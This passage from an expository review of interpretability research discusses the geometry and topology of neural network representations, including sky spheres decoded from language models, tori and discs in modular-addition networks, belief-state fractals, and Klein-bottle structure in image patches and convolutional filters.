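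Santamaria and colleagues also used the colour directions to control what the generators draw. When they asked FLUX for colours from a detailed list of web colours, 81.2% of the results were correct, compared with 52.0% for an earlier method. On a second list, the earlier method did slightly better, with 48.0% against 43.2%. These results show that the generators respond to the directions, which a plot could not have shown.

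Other image networks classify or describe pictures without having to reproduce them. Igali and Shamoi (2026), in *Beyond Color Geometry*, gave eleven such encoders images of 330 standard colour chips, as flat patches and as shaded spheres. They compared the similarities between activations with a model of how people sort colours into 86 overlapping categories. The two encoders trained to fill in missing parts of pictures matched this model best, with a correlation of 0.67 for the shaded spheres, compared with 0.58 for the best of the other nine. These similarity comparisons can't distinguish a surface from a solid.

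Igali and Shamoi measured how tightly the activations cluster by colour category, which bears on whether colours form separate clumps, as the weekdays seem to. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means tight and well-separated clusters, the encoders scored between 0.07 and 0.18. This is some evidence that activations for different colours run into one another, although the scores count only against clumps that match the human colour categories.

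### Places on a flat map

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Gurnee and Tegmark used linear probes to decode the latitude and longitude of places from a language model's activations. Berdnikov and Liokumovich point out in *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) that this method treats the continents and the United States as parts of a flat map.

A flat map has to cut the globe somewhere. Fiji and Samoa are only about 10 degrees of longitude apart, but they lie on opposite sides of the 180° meridian, which the date line roughly follows. Their longitudes are therefore about 178 and −172, and a probe for longitude is trained to place them at opposite ends of its scale. The probe computes a weighted sum of the activations, so its output can't jump when they change only slightly. If a network gave the two countries neighbouring activations, matching their positions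 on a globe, the probe would have to be wrong about at least one of them. It could still score well overall, because few places lie near that meridian.

Suppose a network's activations contain a perfect globe, with three coordinates for each place, and the places are spread evenly over it. The best linear probe then recovers 99% of the variation in latitude, because latitude is almost proportional to height above the equatorial plane, but only 56% of the variation in longitude. If the places all lie in one country the size of the United States, the probe recovers almost all the variation in both, because the globe is nearly flat over that area.

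Accurate predictions of latitude, or of locations within one country, therefore can't show whether the network represents places on a globe or a flat map. Even for the whole world, a probe trained on longitude finds the direction that best separates places from west to east. The network may also have another direction that brings the two ends together, which the probe would ignore. A fairer test would take many pairs of places on opposite sides of the 180° meridian, such as Fiji and Samoa, or towns in Alaska and the far east of Russia. It would then compare the distance between their activations with the distance for pairs equally far apart elsewhere.

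The shape may depend on the wording of the prompt. Bhalla and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B about 4,000 prompts that state a latitude and longitude and ask for the country. They describe the resulting arrangement as a hierarchical tree, which isn't a manifold because it forks. Asking for the country could lead the model to group places by country, even though the prompts give coordinates.

### A map of the night sky

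Berdnikov and Liokumovich make the strongest claim for a closed surface in a language model, and it concerns the night sky. Seen from Earth, the stars appear to lie on the inside of a sphere. Astronomers give their positions as declination and right ascension, which are equivalent to latitude and longitude.

Berdnikov and Liokumovich chose 188 objects: the 85 brightest stars, the 88 official constellations, and 15 galaxies, nebulae and star clusters. They inserted each name into 25 unfinished sentences about what is nearby, such as "stargazers spot X right beside", none of which mention coordinates. They ran the resulting 4,700 prompts through seven open-weights models with 32 to 235 billion parameters and recorded the last token's activation at every layer.

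They then reduced the activations at each layer to eight principal components and fitted a linear regression from those components to the object's position on a sphere of radius 1. To test this, they left out one object at a time, fitted the regression to the others and predicted the missing object's position. In six of the seven models, the best R² was 65 to 85%, with median errors of 12 to 21 degrees. Random guesses would have a median error of 90 degrees.

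This is much better evidence than the linear map for colour words. A regression from eight components can't fit arbitrary positions for 187 objects, and principal component analysis doesn't use the objects' positions in the sky. At some layers of Mistral Large 2, four components were nearly enough. Three held the position in the sky, and the fourth separated stars from constellations.

However, these scores are close to a best case. Berdnikov and Liokumovich tried a more varied set of prompts and kept the types that performed better, which were about the immediate neighbourhood and clearly referred to the night sky. With generic prompts, such as "the temperature of X is", the eight components contained almost no information about position. Using 32 components recovered a weak signal, which faded in later layers. The sphere therefore appears when the model has to name a neighbour, not whenever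 it represents a star.

The sphere was much harder to decode from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weights model from OpenAI, than from the other six models. OpenAI trained this model on a special conversation format, so plain sentences were unusual inputs for it, but putting the prompts into that format made the result worse. When the researchers asked the model for coordinates and let it reason first, however, it located over 70% of the objects to within one degree. The other reasoning models in the study did about as well, and their answers were far more accurate than the positions decoded from their activations. A model can evidently give accurate coordinates without a prominent sphere, and even where the sphere exists, it doesn't seem precise enough to be the source of those answers.

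### How text statistics could produce a sphere

Berdnikov and Liokumovich ask whether their sphere has the same origin as the circle of months, which Karkada and colleagues trace to how often words occur together. A small example suggests that it could. It has six objects, one at each pole of the sky and four evenly spaced around its equator. Each object has a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.4 with each of its four neighbours and 0.1 with the object opposite.

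| Pattern | Result of multiplying by the table | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for all six | 1 + 4 × 0.4 + 0.1 | 2.7 |
| 1 for one object, −1 for its opposite, 0 for the rest (three patterns) | 1 − 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 1 for one opposite pair, −1 for another, 0 for the third (two independent patterns) | 1 + 0.1 − 2 × 0.4 | 0.3 |

As with the seasons, the constant pattern drops out. The three patterns with an eigenvalue of 0.9 then dominate. They are the up–down, left–right and front–back coordinates, and they place all six objects on a sphere. The same happens for any number of evenly spread objects if their similarity depends only on the angle between them and falls smoothly as that angle grows. A sphere can come from objects around the sky that writers tend to mention with their neighbours, just as a horseshoe can come from any ordered sequence in which similarity fades with distance.

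If this account is right, the sphere is a real regularity in the model, but it reflects little more than which objects are near each other. The account also fits the failure of the generic prompts, since a star's temperature is unrelated to which stars are near it. A researcher could test the account by building the co-occurrence table for the 188 names and checking whether it predicts both the overall shape and the errors in the decoded positions.

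### A sphere or a flat chart of the sky

A network might instead store declination and right ascension as a flat chart. Distinguishing a flat chart from a sphere takes some care because the sphere's first coordinate, height above the sky's equator, is almost proportional to declination.

Berdnikov and Liokumovich compared distances. They calculated the squared distance between the activations for every pair of objects, and fitted it as a weighted sum of the squared differences in each coordinate:

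| Sphere | Flat chart |
|---|---|
| sin(declination) | declination |
| cos(declination) × sin(right ascension) | right ascension |
| cos(declination) × cos(right ascension) | |

They used squared distances because these add up when a representation combines several independent coordinates. If the network used a flat chart, right ascension would need a positive weight, since two objects on either side of the chart's cut would be far apart. Its weight was zero or negative. The sphere's second and third coordinates, which the chart lacks, had clearly positive weights.

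The regression scores support the same conclusion. If the eight components contained only a perfect flat chart, and the objects were spread evenly over the sky, a linear regression could recover 99% of the variation in the sphere's first coordinate, 56% in the second and none in the third. The average is 52%, below the reported 65 to 85%.

Together these results make a plain flat chart very unlikely. They don't rule out a chart that curls round until its edges almost meet, because distances on it would match a sphere's except near the gap between the edges. Before comparing distances, Berdnikov and Liokumovich removed the constellations that cross the line where right ascension jumps from 360° to 0°. The most direct test would check whether neighbours across that line are as close in activation space as neighbours elsewhere. The gap could be somewhere else, so the test should cover other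 lines as well.

### From decoded positions to a closed surface

Berdnikov and Liokumovich show that three coordinates can be recovered from the activations. To form a closed surface, the activations must also stay at a suitable distance from the centre and cover every direction. A probe could recover each star's direction just as well if the activations filled a solid ball.

The researchers tested whether the models have a three-dimensional map that includes each star's distance from Earth. They removed the objects with the largest errors, used the regression to place the rest in three dimensions, and measured how far each was from the centre. This radius showed no consistent relation to the star's real distance, so the models seem to map positions in the sky but not distances from Earth. The radius varied with the type of object, with constellations farther out and stars closer in, and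 depended slightly on how often texts mention the object.

The activations are therefore not on a single sphere of constant radius, but a dented sphere is still topologically a sphere. The separation between stars and constellations is more of a problem. If the two groups lie apart, they form two spheres, with Betti numbers (2, 0, 2). If intermediate activations connect them, the result is a thick shell rather than a surface. A researcher could reasonably treat the type of object as a separate concept and subtract each group's average before looking for a sphere. Estimates of local dimension would then show whether two coordinates are enough.

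The map's resolution is another limit. If the 188 objects were spread evenly over the sky, each would be about 16 degrees from its neighbours, which is close to the size of the errors. The regression therefore places a typical object in the right neighbourhood but not reliably in the right spot within it. If a model stored only which of several equal patches of sky contains each object, and a probe placed every object at the centre of its patch, the median error would be about 21 degrees with 15 patches and 12 degrees with 46. A few dozen clumps spread around a sphere could explain the accuracy.

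Leaving out one object at a time does little to exclude the possibility that the map is only a collection of familiar groups. When Betelgeuse is left out, the regression is still fitted to the constellation Orion, the Orion Nebula and several of Orion's other bright stars, so it can locate Betelgeuse even if the model only groups it with them. A harder test would leave out everything within 30 degrees of a chosen point, which is about 7% of the sky, or 13 objects on average. If the regression still put the missing objects in the right places relative to one another, the map would have to be more than a collection of such groups.

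Researchers could test whether activations fill the gaps by adding fainter stars with proper names. If the activations form a continuous sphere, the fainter stars' activations would fall between those of the brighter stars, but if the model stores clumps, they would join the nearest clump.

Berdnikov and Liokumovich do not report a persistent homology test, although their data would allow one. Averaging over the 25 prompts gives one point per object. On an evenly covered sphere, 188 points leave a gap of about 0.16 of the radius, well below the limit of 0.586 for samples without noise. Noise is probably the obstacle. With an R² of 65 to 85%, the root-mean-square error in the predicted positions is 0.39 to 0.59 of the radius. Some of this error may come from a smooth distortion of the sphere, which would not be a problem, but if it is mostly random scatter, it is too large for the theorem's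 guarantee to hold.

A long-lasting void in the barcode would still show that the points surround an empty centre and leave no large hole in the surface but, as with the octahedron, it would not show that the regions between the points are part of the shape.

They also don't report any steering, so we don't yet know whether the models use the sphere to answer. The constellations Taurus, Gemini, Cancer and Leo lie in that order along a great circle, the sky's equivalent of a straight line. A researcher could take the prompt "the closest constellation to X is", start from the activation for a star in Taurus and move it along the decoded sphere towards Leo. If the model uses the sphere, its answers should pass through Gemini and Cancer, while moving the activation by the same amount in other directions should not change the answer. As with weekdays, the test would be most informative well before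 the output, at the earliest layer where the sphere is clear.

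## Small networks with a known answer: torus, disc and fractal

Small networks trained on one artificial task are easier to check than language models, because the researcher writes the rule that produces the data and can work out which shapes would solve the task before looking for them. Nobody knows in advance what shape the stars should have inside a language model, so the evidence there has to come entirely from noisy activations. One well-studied artificial task is addition with numbers that wrap around, where some networks contain a torus and others a disc. Another is predicting the output of a machine whose inner state is hidden, where the activations form a fractal.

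### The clock and the pizza

In addition modulo 59, a network receives two whole numbers a and b from 0 to 58 and must output the remainder when their sum is divided by 59. For example, 50 + 12 gives 3. There are only 59² = 3,481 possible questions. Trained networks usually learn embeddings that place the 59 numbers around a circle, or around several circles at once:

E(a) = (cos θₐ, sin θₐ), with θₐ = 2πfa/59

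The frequency f is a whole number that differs from circle to circle. Consecutive numbers are neighbours when f = 1, but when f = 17, adding 1 moves 17 places around the circle, so the neighbours of 0 are 7 and 52.

*Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven studies of modular addition in which a two-dimensional circle appeared. Neural collapse, a theory of classification networks, instead predicts that the answers end up equally far from one another, which takes 58 dimensions for the 59 answers here.

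Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, explained how a one-layer transformer, a small version of the networks behind modern language models, could add with these circles. On a clock, you find the time three hours after ten o'clock by turning the hand through a further three hours' worth of angle. In coordinates, turning looks like this:

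cos(θₐ + θ_b) = cos θₐ cos θ_b − sin θₐ sin θ_b

The network has to multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other, which attention can do. The result is a point on a circle whose angle gives the answer. Researchers call this the clock.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, studied networks whose attention weights are constant, so attention can't multiply anything. They proposed that these networks simply add the two embeddings:

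E(a) + E(b) = 2 cos((θₐ − θ_b)/2) × (cos((θₐ + θ_b)/2), sin((θₐ + θ_b)/2))

All the pairs with the same answer lie on one line through the centre of a disc. The network can find the answer by identifying which thin slice of the disc contains a pair's point, which is why the method is called pizza. When Zhong and colleagues reduced such a network's embeddings to a single circle, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its output scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

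The pizza method has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their sum lies at the centre, where all the slices meet. Since 59 is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. Using several circles helps, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one are usually not on another. The network answered 32.8% of questions correctly with one circle and 91.4% with three.

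Both accounts start from the same circles, so a plot of the embeddings can't distinguish them. Zhong and colleagues also trained some networks whose embeddings formed lines or looping curves instead, so the shape can depend on details of the network and its training even when the task is the same.

### How the wiring decides between a torus and a disc

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argue that the clock and pizza networks work in much the same way. They studied the neurons in the first layer after the network combines the two embeddings. Earlier work by the same group, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), found that a simple formula describes the input to such a neuron well:

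N(a, b) = cos(θₐ + φ_L) + cos(θ_b + φ_R)

The phases φ_L and φ_R are fixed angles that determine which a and which b excite the neuron most. The researchers grouped the neurons by frequency. A group of m neurons turns each question into a point in m dimensions, and the formula makes it possible to derive the shape of all 3,481 points. Expanding the cosines gives

N(a, b) = cos φ_L cos θₐ − sin φ_L sin θₐ + cos φ_R cos θ_b − sin φ_R sin θ_b

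Only four quantities here depend on the question: cos θₐ, sin θₐ, cos θ_b and sin θ_b. If φ_L and φ_R vary independently from neuron to neuron, the group preserves all four. The points then lie on a torus, with one circle for a and another for b. If the two phases of each neuron are equal, the formula shortens to

N(a, b) = cos φ (cos θₐ + cos θ_b) − sin φ (sin θₐ + sin θ_b)

The group now preserves only two quantities, which are the coordinates of E(a) + E(b), so the points lie on the pizza disc. The disc is a flattened torus. To get from one to the other, you add the coordinates of the two circles:

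(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) → (x₁ + x₃, x₂ + x₄)

Flattening merges questions that differ only in order, such as 3 + 8 and 8 + 3, which reduces the 3,481 points to 1,770. Ignoring only the order of the two numbers would turn a continuous torus into a Möbius strip, a band with a half twist and a single edge. The disc also puts every pair of exactly opposite positions at its centre. Both shapes have an edge, made up of the questions in which a = b, so neither is a closed surface.

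Which shape a network learns depends largely on how it combines the embeddings. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared four designs, two with attention and two without, and ran a principal component analysis on one group of neurons from each:

| Design | How it combines the embeddings | Principal components | First-layer shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP-Add | adds them | two explain over 99% of the variance | disc |
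| Constant attention ("pizza") | mixes them with fixed weights | two explain over 99% | disc |
| Trainable attention ("clock") | mixes them with learned weights | two explain over 99% | disc |
| MLP-Concat | places them side by side | four explain about 25% each | torus |

Each neuron in MLP-Add receives only the sum of the embeddings, so its two phases must be equal. In MLP-Concat, each neuron has separate weights for a and b, so its phases can differ. Surprisingly, the trainable-attention network, which Zhong and colleagues had published as an example of a clock, has the same disc as the others.

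Principal components can't distinguish an exact disc from a very flat torus. If two directions account for 99% of the variance, a torus could still extend into the remaining directions by up to about a tenth of its width.

To see how typical these examples are, the researchers trained at least 703 networks with one hidden layer and recorded which question activated each neuron most. A neuron with equal phases is activated most by a question with a = b. In MLP-Add, the recorded questions were on or very near the line a = b. In the attention networks they were mostly close to it, and in MLP-Concat they were spread widely. The two attention designs differed by 0.034 from each other and by 0.17 to 0.20 from MLP-Concat, on a measure that is zero for identical distributions.

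### Holes in each layer

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained 100 copies of each model with one, two and three layers, and used persistent homology to estimate the Betti numbers of the neuron groups. In the first layer, MLP-Concat produced a torus, while the other designs mostly produced a disc. From the second layer on, MLP-Concat produced a circle, and the others produced either a disc or a circle.

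Persistent homology suits these networks far better than it suits language models, because the sample includes every possible question. On an ideal torus made from two circles of radius 1, the reach is 1 and the gap is about 0.075, well within the limits for recovering the right holes. A sphere with two loops attached would have the same Betti numbers as a torus, but the neuron formula predicts a torus here, and the four equal principal components match that prediction.

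In the three designs that start from a disc, the output is a flat ring, because the network responds more weakly when a and b are far apart on the circle. The ring has the same Betti numbers as a circle, but it is a surface with two edges. In some networks, persistent homology identified the output as a disc because the hole was too small to detect. The researchers attributed every such result they checked by hand to this problem.

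They conclude that the clock does not occur naturally and that all the designs compute versions of the same map from a torus to a circle. The evidence that the first layers have similar shapes is strong, but the claim about the clock is overstated. Some neurons in the trainable-attention networks also contain a term that depends on a + b, as the clock requires. The two attention designs also differ by 0.775 on gradient symmetricity, which measures how similarly the output responds to small changes in either embedding. Zhong and colleagues introduced this measure to tell clocks from pizzas. An appendix to the newer paper describes the attention networks as "far from vector addition", which is hard to reconcile with the disc.

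### A closed surface made of pairs

The torus in MLP-Concat is a closed surface, but it doesn't represent a single concept family. The numbers from 0 to 58 form a circle, and each question contains two of them, so each point on the torus stands for a pair such as (3, 8). The torus is also temporary, because the answer is a single number and the network has to reduce the torus to a circle by the time it produces an output.

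The data consist of 3,481 separate points, because the network never receives a number between 7 and 8. The continuous torus comes from the formula. The days of the week are also separate points, but the gaps between them are much larger.

The exact shapes may not carry over to large language models. A network trained only on addition modulo 59 benefits from circles on which the numbers wrap around after 59. Llama 3.1 8B has to do many kinds of arithmetic, and it answers questions about months by computing an ordinary sum. The effect of the wiring seems more likely to carry over. If a network adds two representations before passing them to any neuron, it can lose the distinction between them and so fail to form a closed surface.

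### Tracking a hidden state

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to predict the output of a machine with three hidden states, known as the Mess3 process. At each step, the machine stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to one of the other two with probability 0.05 each. It then prints A, B or C. The letter matches the new state with probability 0.85, and each of the other letters has a probability of 0.075. The network receives only the letters, but the probabilities of the next letter depend on the hidden state.

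The best possible predictor keeps a running probability for each hidden state, called a belief state. After each letter, it updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule:

new belief in state j ∝ P(letter | j) × Σᵢ (old belief in state i) × P(i → j)

The symbol ∝ means that the three results are then rescaled to add up to 1. Here are a few examples, with each state named after its matching letter:

| Letters so far | State A | State B | State C |
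|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| A, A | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| A, B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |
| B, A | 0.593 | 0.355 | 0.052 |

Since the three probabilities add up to 1, each belief is a point in a triangle. The corners represent certainty about one state, and the centre represents complete ignorance. Each new letter squeezes the whole triangle towards one corner. After one letter, the possible beliefs lie in three distorted copies of the triangle, and after two letters, they lie in nine partly overlapping copies. Repeating this forever produces a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller and smaller versions of itself.

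The fractal is low-dimensional because it lies in a flat triangle, but it is not a manifold. It has gaps of every size near each corner, so it never looks like a piece of a line or a sheet, however far you zoom in. Even if the beliefs filled the triangle, they would form a disc, which is not a closed surface because it has an edge. With four hidden states, the beliefs would lie in a solid tetrahedron. If the predictor could always rule out at least one state, they could cover just the tetrahedron's surface, which is topologically a sphere.

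### Recovering the fractal

To look for the fractal, Shai and colleagues recorded the activations for all possible sequences of letters and calculated the correct belief for each. They fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in each final-layer activation to the three probabilities. The mapped activations closely matched the fractal, with a mean squared error of 0.0004.

A regression with a fractal target might produce a fractal from almost any data, so the researchers tested for this. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the regression mapped every activation to the centre of the triangle. When they fitted it to only 20% of the data, it still reproduced the pattern in the other 80%. The fractal also emerged gradually during training. These results are good evidence that the network's activations contain the beliefs.

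The match has limited resolution, however. An error of 0.0004 corresponds to a typical distance of about 0.02, so the match can't show details smaller than that. The network also reads at most ten letters at a time, so there are at most 88,572 sequences. The researchers recovered a finite set of points that follows the first few levels of the fractal.

The Mess3 result also has a simpler explanation. In this process, the probability that the next letter is A equals 0.114 plus 0.659 times the belief in state A, and the same holds for B and C. The next-letter probabilities therefore form a smaller copy of the same fractal. A network trained to predict the next letter has to compute them even if it doesn't track the hidden state for any other purpose.

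Shai and colleagues tested this possibility with another process, which outputs two random bits and then a third bit that shows whether they differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between beliefs with an R² of 0.95, but matched those between next-bit predictions with an R² of only 0.31. The network therefore preserves distinctions that matter only for later bits. They could recover these beliefs only by combining the activations from all the layers, which also gave the regression more inputs.

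Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that solves the three-bit task without representing the beliefs linearly, so the geometry they found isn't the only possible solution. The shape can also change within a single network. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes a different fractal in the middle of networks trained on Mess3. There, attention adds up one fixed vector for each earlier letter, with less weight on older letters. Only later processing turns this sum into the correct beliefs.

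### Curved beliefs in a large language model

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, looked for beliefs about continuous quantities in an existing language model, Llama 3.2 1B. They gave it long lists of whole numbers from 0 to 999, drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve). After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely followed the same curve, so it had evidently estimated both the mean and the standard deviation, a measure of spread.

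In the second-to-last layer, the activations for means from 300 to 700 formed a smooth, bent curve. The activations for standard deviations from 20 to 200 formed another, roughly at right angles to it. If both quantities vary, the activations should form a sheet with edges where the researchers' chosen ranges end. Wider ranges would not close the sheet, because neither a mean nor a standard deviation returns to its starting value.

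Sarfati and colleagues also tried to build the sheet by adding the two curves, assuming that the mean and the standard deviation each had its own part of the activation. The predicted positions clearly differed from the real ones. This doesn't affect the topology, but it is evidence that the two quantities don't simply add.

The bend matters for steering. When the researchers moved activations in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards a mean of 700, the predicted distribution became much too wide at the midpoint. Moving them along the curve kept the width close to 100.

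This result is surprising. In the last layer, where they described this steering, the model converts activations into scores for each number almost linearly, and the scores act as logarithms of the probabilities. Averaging the logarithms of two equally wide bell curves gives a third bell curve of the same width, centred halfway between them. A model whose scores followed the bell curve exactly could therefore be steered in a straight line. Llama's scores are probably inaccurate far from the mean, where the probabilities are tiny.

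"Belief" also has a looser meaning here than in the Mess3 experiments. Shai and colleagues compared activations with the correct probabilities of hidden states. Sarfati and colleagues labelled theirs by the distribution that produced the numbers, and the model did not update like a standard Bayesian observer. After 1,000 numbers with a mean of 300, they switched the mean to 700. Llama's predicted mean moved quickly to the new value, while its predicted distribution widened and took about 300 numbers to narrow again. After those 300 numbers, an observer who assumed a single unchanging distribution would have estimated a mean of 392 and a standard deviation of 196. An observer who expected occasional switches would also have adapted quickly, so the comparison doesn't show that Llama's response was poor.

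### From artificial sequences to ordinary text

Large models can track hidden states when prompted with artificial data. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports that linear probes recovered belief states from Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weights language model, as it read sequences from several hidden-state machines. The probes did much better than probes fitted to random or shuffled beliefs. For every machine except Mess3, the activations also predicted the beliefs better than the correct next-token probabilities did.

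Ordinary text is a harder case, because nobody can write down its hidden states. Shai and colleagues used machines with three to five states. They expect natural language to need more dimensions than an activation has, so a model could store its beliefs only in compressed form. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a search of Gemma-2-9B for triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts, which found 13 candidates. In three of them, an activation's position in the shape helped with prediction near the corners, and in four it helped in the interior. The paper calls this preliminary evidence.

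Even a confirmed belief triangle would not be a concept manifold. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) distinguishes belief geometry, in which each point is a set of probabilities over a variable's values, from concept geometry, which is the arrangement of the values themselves. For the days of the week, the beliefs would fill a six-dimensional solid with seven corners, and the weekday ring describes how those corners are arranged.

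If a language model flattened that solid onto the plane of the ring, an even split between Monday and Wednesday would point towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues did not find this in their sentences about uncertain days.

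## Image patches and image filters: the circle and the Klein bottle

The best-known closed surface in this field comes from photographs rather than a neural network. In *On the Local Behavior of Spaces of Natural Images*, Carlsson, Ishkhanov and colleagues (2008) argued that tiny patches of natural photographs concentrate around a Klein bottle. Researchers have since looked for the same shape in networks trained to recognise images and have found circles, some of which lie on the Klein bottle, but not the whole surface.

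### Patches as points on a sphere

Each patch is three by three pixels, so it is a list of nine brightness values. According to the survey *Topology and Data* (Carlsson, 2009), Lee, Mumford and Pedersen took 5,000 random patches from each of a large set of black-and-white photographs of Groningen and the surrounding countryside. They kept the 20% with the highest contrast, because most patches show a nearly uniform bit of wall or sky. They then subtracted each patch's average brightness and rescaled all the patches to the same contrast. This left about 4.5 million points on what is topologically a seven-dimensional sphere.

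The points are spread over the whole sphere, but much more densely in some places than in others. Carlsson and colleagues therefore looked only at the densest parts. For each patch, they measured the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour and kept the patches with the shortest distances. A larger k smooths out more of the detail in this estimate of density.

They then used persistent homology. To keep the computation small, they chose 50 patches as landmarks and used the other patches to decide which landmarks to join.

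| Patches | Density setting | Holes found | Simplest matching shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| random sample of 50,000 | densest 30%, k = 300 | one loop | circle |
| the same sample | densest 30%, k = 15 | five loops | three crossing circles |
| 10,000 from the full set | densest 10%, k = 100 | no void | three crossing circles |
| the same 10,000, plus patches near 30 chosen points | densest 10%, k = 100 | two loops and a void | Klein bottle |

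The patches on the first circle are ramps, which go steadily from dark to bright in some direction. The other two circles also contain stripes, vertical on one circle and horizontal on the other. Each crosses the first circle at two points. The crossings divide the three circles into eight arcs that meet at four points, which gives 8 − 4 + 1 = 5 loops.

### The two angles behind the Klein bottle

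A simple formula produces ramps, stripes and everything in between. Sheng (2026), in *From the Topology of Natural Images to Topological CNNs*, writes it in a form equivalent to

p(x, y) = cos φ · t² + sin φ · t, with t = x cos θ + y sin θ

where x and y are the pixel's column and row, numbered −1, 0 and 1. The angle θ is the direction in which the brightness changes, and φ sets the profile of the change:

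| φ | Profile |
|---|---|
| 0° | dark stripe between bright sides |
| 90° | ramp from dark to bright |
| 180° | bright stripe between dark sides |
| 270° | ramp from bright to dark |

Pairs of angles usually form a torus, but here two different pairs describe each patch. Adding 180° to θ changes t to −t, which leaves t² unchanged and reverses the ramp. Changing φ to −φ has the same effect, so (θ, φ) and (θ + 180°, −φ) describe the same patch.

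The patches can be laid out on a rectangle, with θ running from 0° to 180° across the page and φ running from 0° to 360° up it. The top and bottom edges join directly, because φ = 0° and φ = 360° give the same profile. The left and right edges join with one of them turned upside down, because a dark-to-bright ramp at θ = 180° is the same patch as a bright-to-dark ramp at θ = 0°. Joining the edges of a rectangle in this way makes a Klein bottle.

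On the rectangle, the ramps lie on two horizontal lines, at φ = 90° and φ = 270°, which the twist joins into one circle. The vertical line at θ = 0° is the circle with vertical stripes, and the one at θ = 90° is the circle with horizontal stripes. Together the three circles cut the Klein bottle into four pieces, each with a dark or bright diagonal stripe in the middle.

The surface is two-dimensional only because the researchers fixed the brightness and contrast of the patches. If those could vary, a patch described by this formula would need four coordinates. Fixing them is reasonable, since brightening a photograph doesn't change what it shows, but it is a choice, like sampling only fully saturated colours.

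### How the void appeared

The void was hard to find. It didn't appear in the sample of 50,000 when Carlsson and colleagues relaxed the density setting to 40% or 50%, in the 10,000 patches from the densest tenth of the full set, or in a larger sample from that tenth. They reasoned that diagonal stripes should be the rarest patches on the Klein bottle, so the data might cover the three circles but leave holes in the four pieces between them.

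They therefore chose 30 random points from the part of the model that contains slanted stripes, found the real patches closest to each point among the densest tenth, and added those patches to the 10,000. The void then appeared, together with two loops, and all three lasted over roughly the same range of distances, from 0.15 to 0.35. These counts were modulo 2, and a further count modulo 3 matched a Klein bottle and not a torus.

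Later accounts can leave this step out. Sheng's slides, for example, present the void as a property of the densest tenth itself. The omission matters because the homology confirmed a surface that the researchers had already proposed and used to select the data. The added patches do come from real photographs, so slanted stripes exist in the dense region. But a void can't appear until all four pieces are covered, and the researchers knew from the model where to look. They also added points computed from the whole theoretical Klein bottle and got the same Betti numbers, but this is a weaker check because such points could produce those numbers on their own.

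A good control would draw a different surface through the same three circles and add the real patches nearest to it. If the resulting set of patches also had that surface's Betti numbers, the method would be too permissive to identify the Klein bottle.

Even then, the surface would describe only where patches are most common. *Move Schedules* (2021), a paper on computing persistent homology, reports that around 60% of the high-contrast patches lie close to a model of the Klein bottle, in a region that covers about 21% of the sphere. This is about three times the share that an even spread would put there, but roughly 40% of the patches lie outside that region.

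Lee, Mumford and Pedersen had already described the same data with a different surface, made up of blurred steps from dark to bright that vary in direction and in where they cross the patch. This surface has a boundary because a step that moves far enough leaves the patch. Carlsson describes it as an annulus, a flat ring. According to Sheng, about half the patches lie within 26 degrees of it, in a region that covers only 9% of the sphere. A surface with a boundary can therefore also summarize the patches well, but we can't tell from these figures which surface fits better, because the two regions have different widths.

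The camera may also have affected the result, because a square grid of pixels favours vertical and horizontal patterns. These patterns are also common in the world, and Carlsson suspects that both factors contribute. The three circles appeared again in patches of five by five pixels, which sample slanted patterns more finely, so they are not just an artifact of the smallest grid.

### Circles in the filters of trained networks

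A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across an image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds the results, so a filter responds most strongly to patches that look like it. A three-by-three filter is a list of nine numbers, just like a three-by-three patch, so researchers can analyse both in the same way. But filters are weights rather than activations, so the shape they form together is not a concept manifold.

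Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson (2018), in *Exposition and Interpretation of the Topology of Neural Networks*, trained over a thousand networks and pooled the filters of many copies. They used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. They also examined VGG16, an existing network with 13 convolutional layers, trained on the much larger ImageNet collection.

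| Network | Layer | Filters | Density setting | Main shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 6,400 | densest 30%, k = 200 | circle of ramps |
| MNIST | 2 | 204,800 | densest 10%, k = 10 | very weak circle |
| CIFAR-10 in grey | 1 | 6,400 | densest 50%, k = 200 | five clusters |
| CIFAR-10 in grey | 2 | 204,800 | densest 10%, k = 15 | circle of ramps |
| CIFAR-10 in colour | 1 | 11,520 | densest 14%, k = 200 | circle of ramps |
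| CIFAR-10 in colour | 1 | 11,520 | densest 35%, k = 100 | three circles |
| CIFAR-10 in colour, no pooling | 1 | 11,808 | densest 32%, k = 200 | two circles |
| VGG16 | 2–12 | varies | densest 30–40%, k = 100 | circle of ramps |

The circle of ramps appears in different datasets and at different depths, which is good evidence that training tends to produce such filters. The first layer of VGG16 had only 192 filters, too few to show any clear shape.

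The circle does not always last. In the networks trained on grey CIFAR-10 images, Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson saw it form in the first layer after 400 training steps and break apart at 500. It began to appear in the second layer at 2,000. In *Topological Approaches to Deep Learning* (2018), Carlsson and Brüel Gabrielsson describe the first-layer circle as lasting from about 200 steps to 900, so the exact timing is uncertain.

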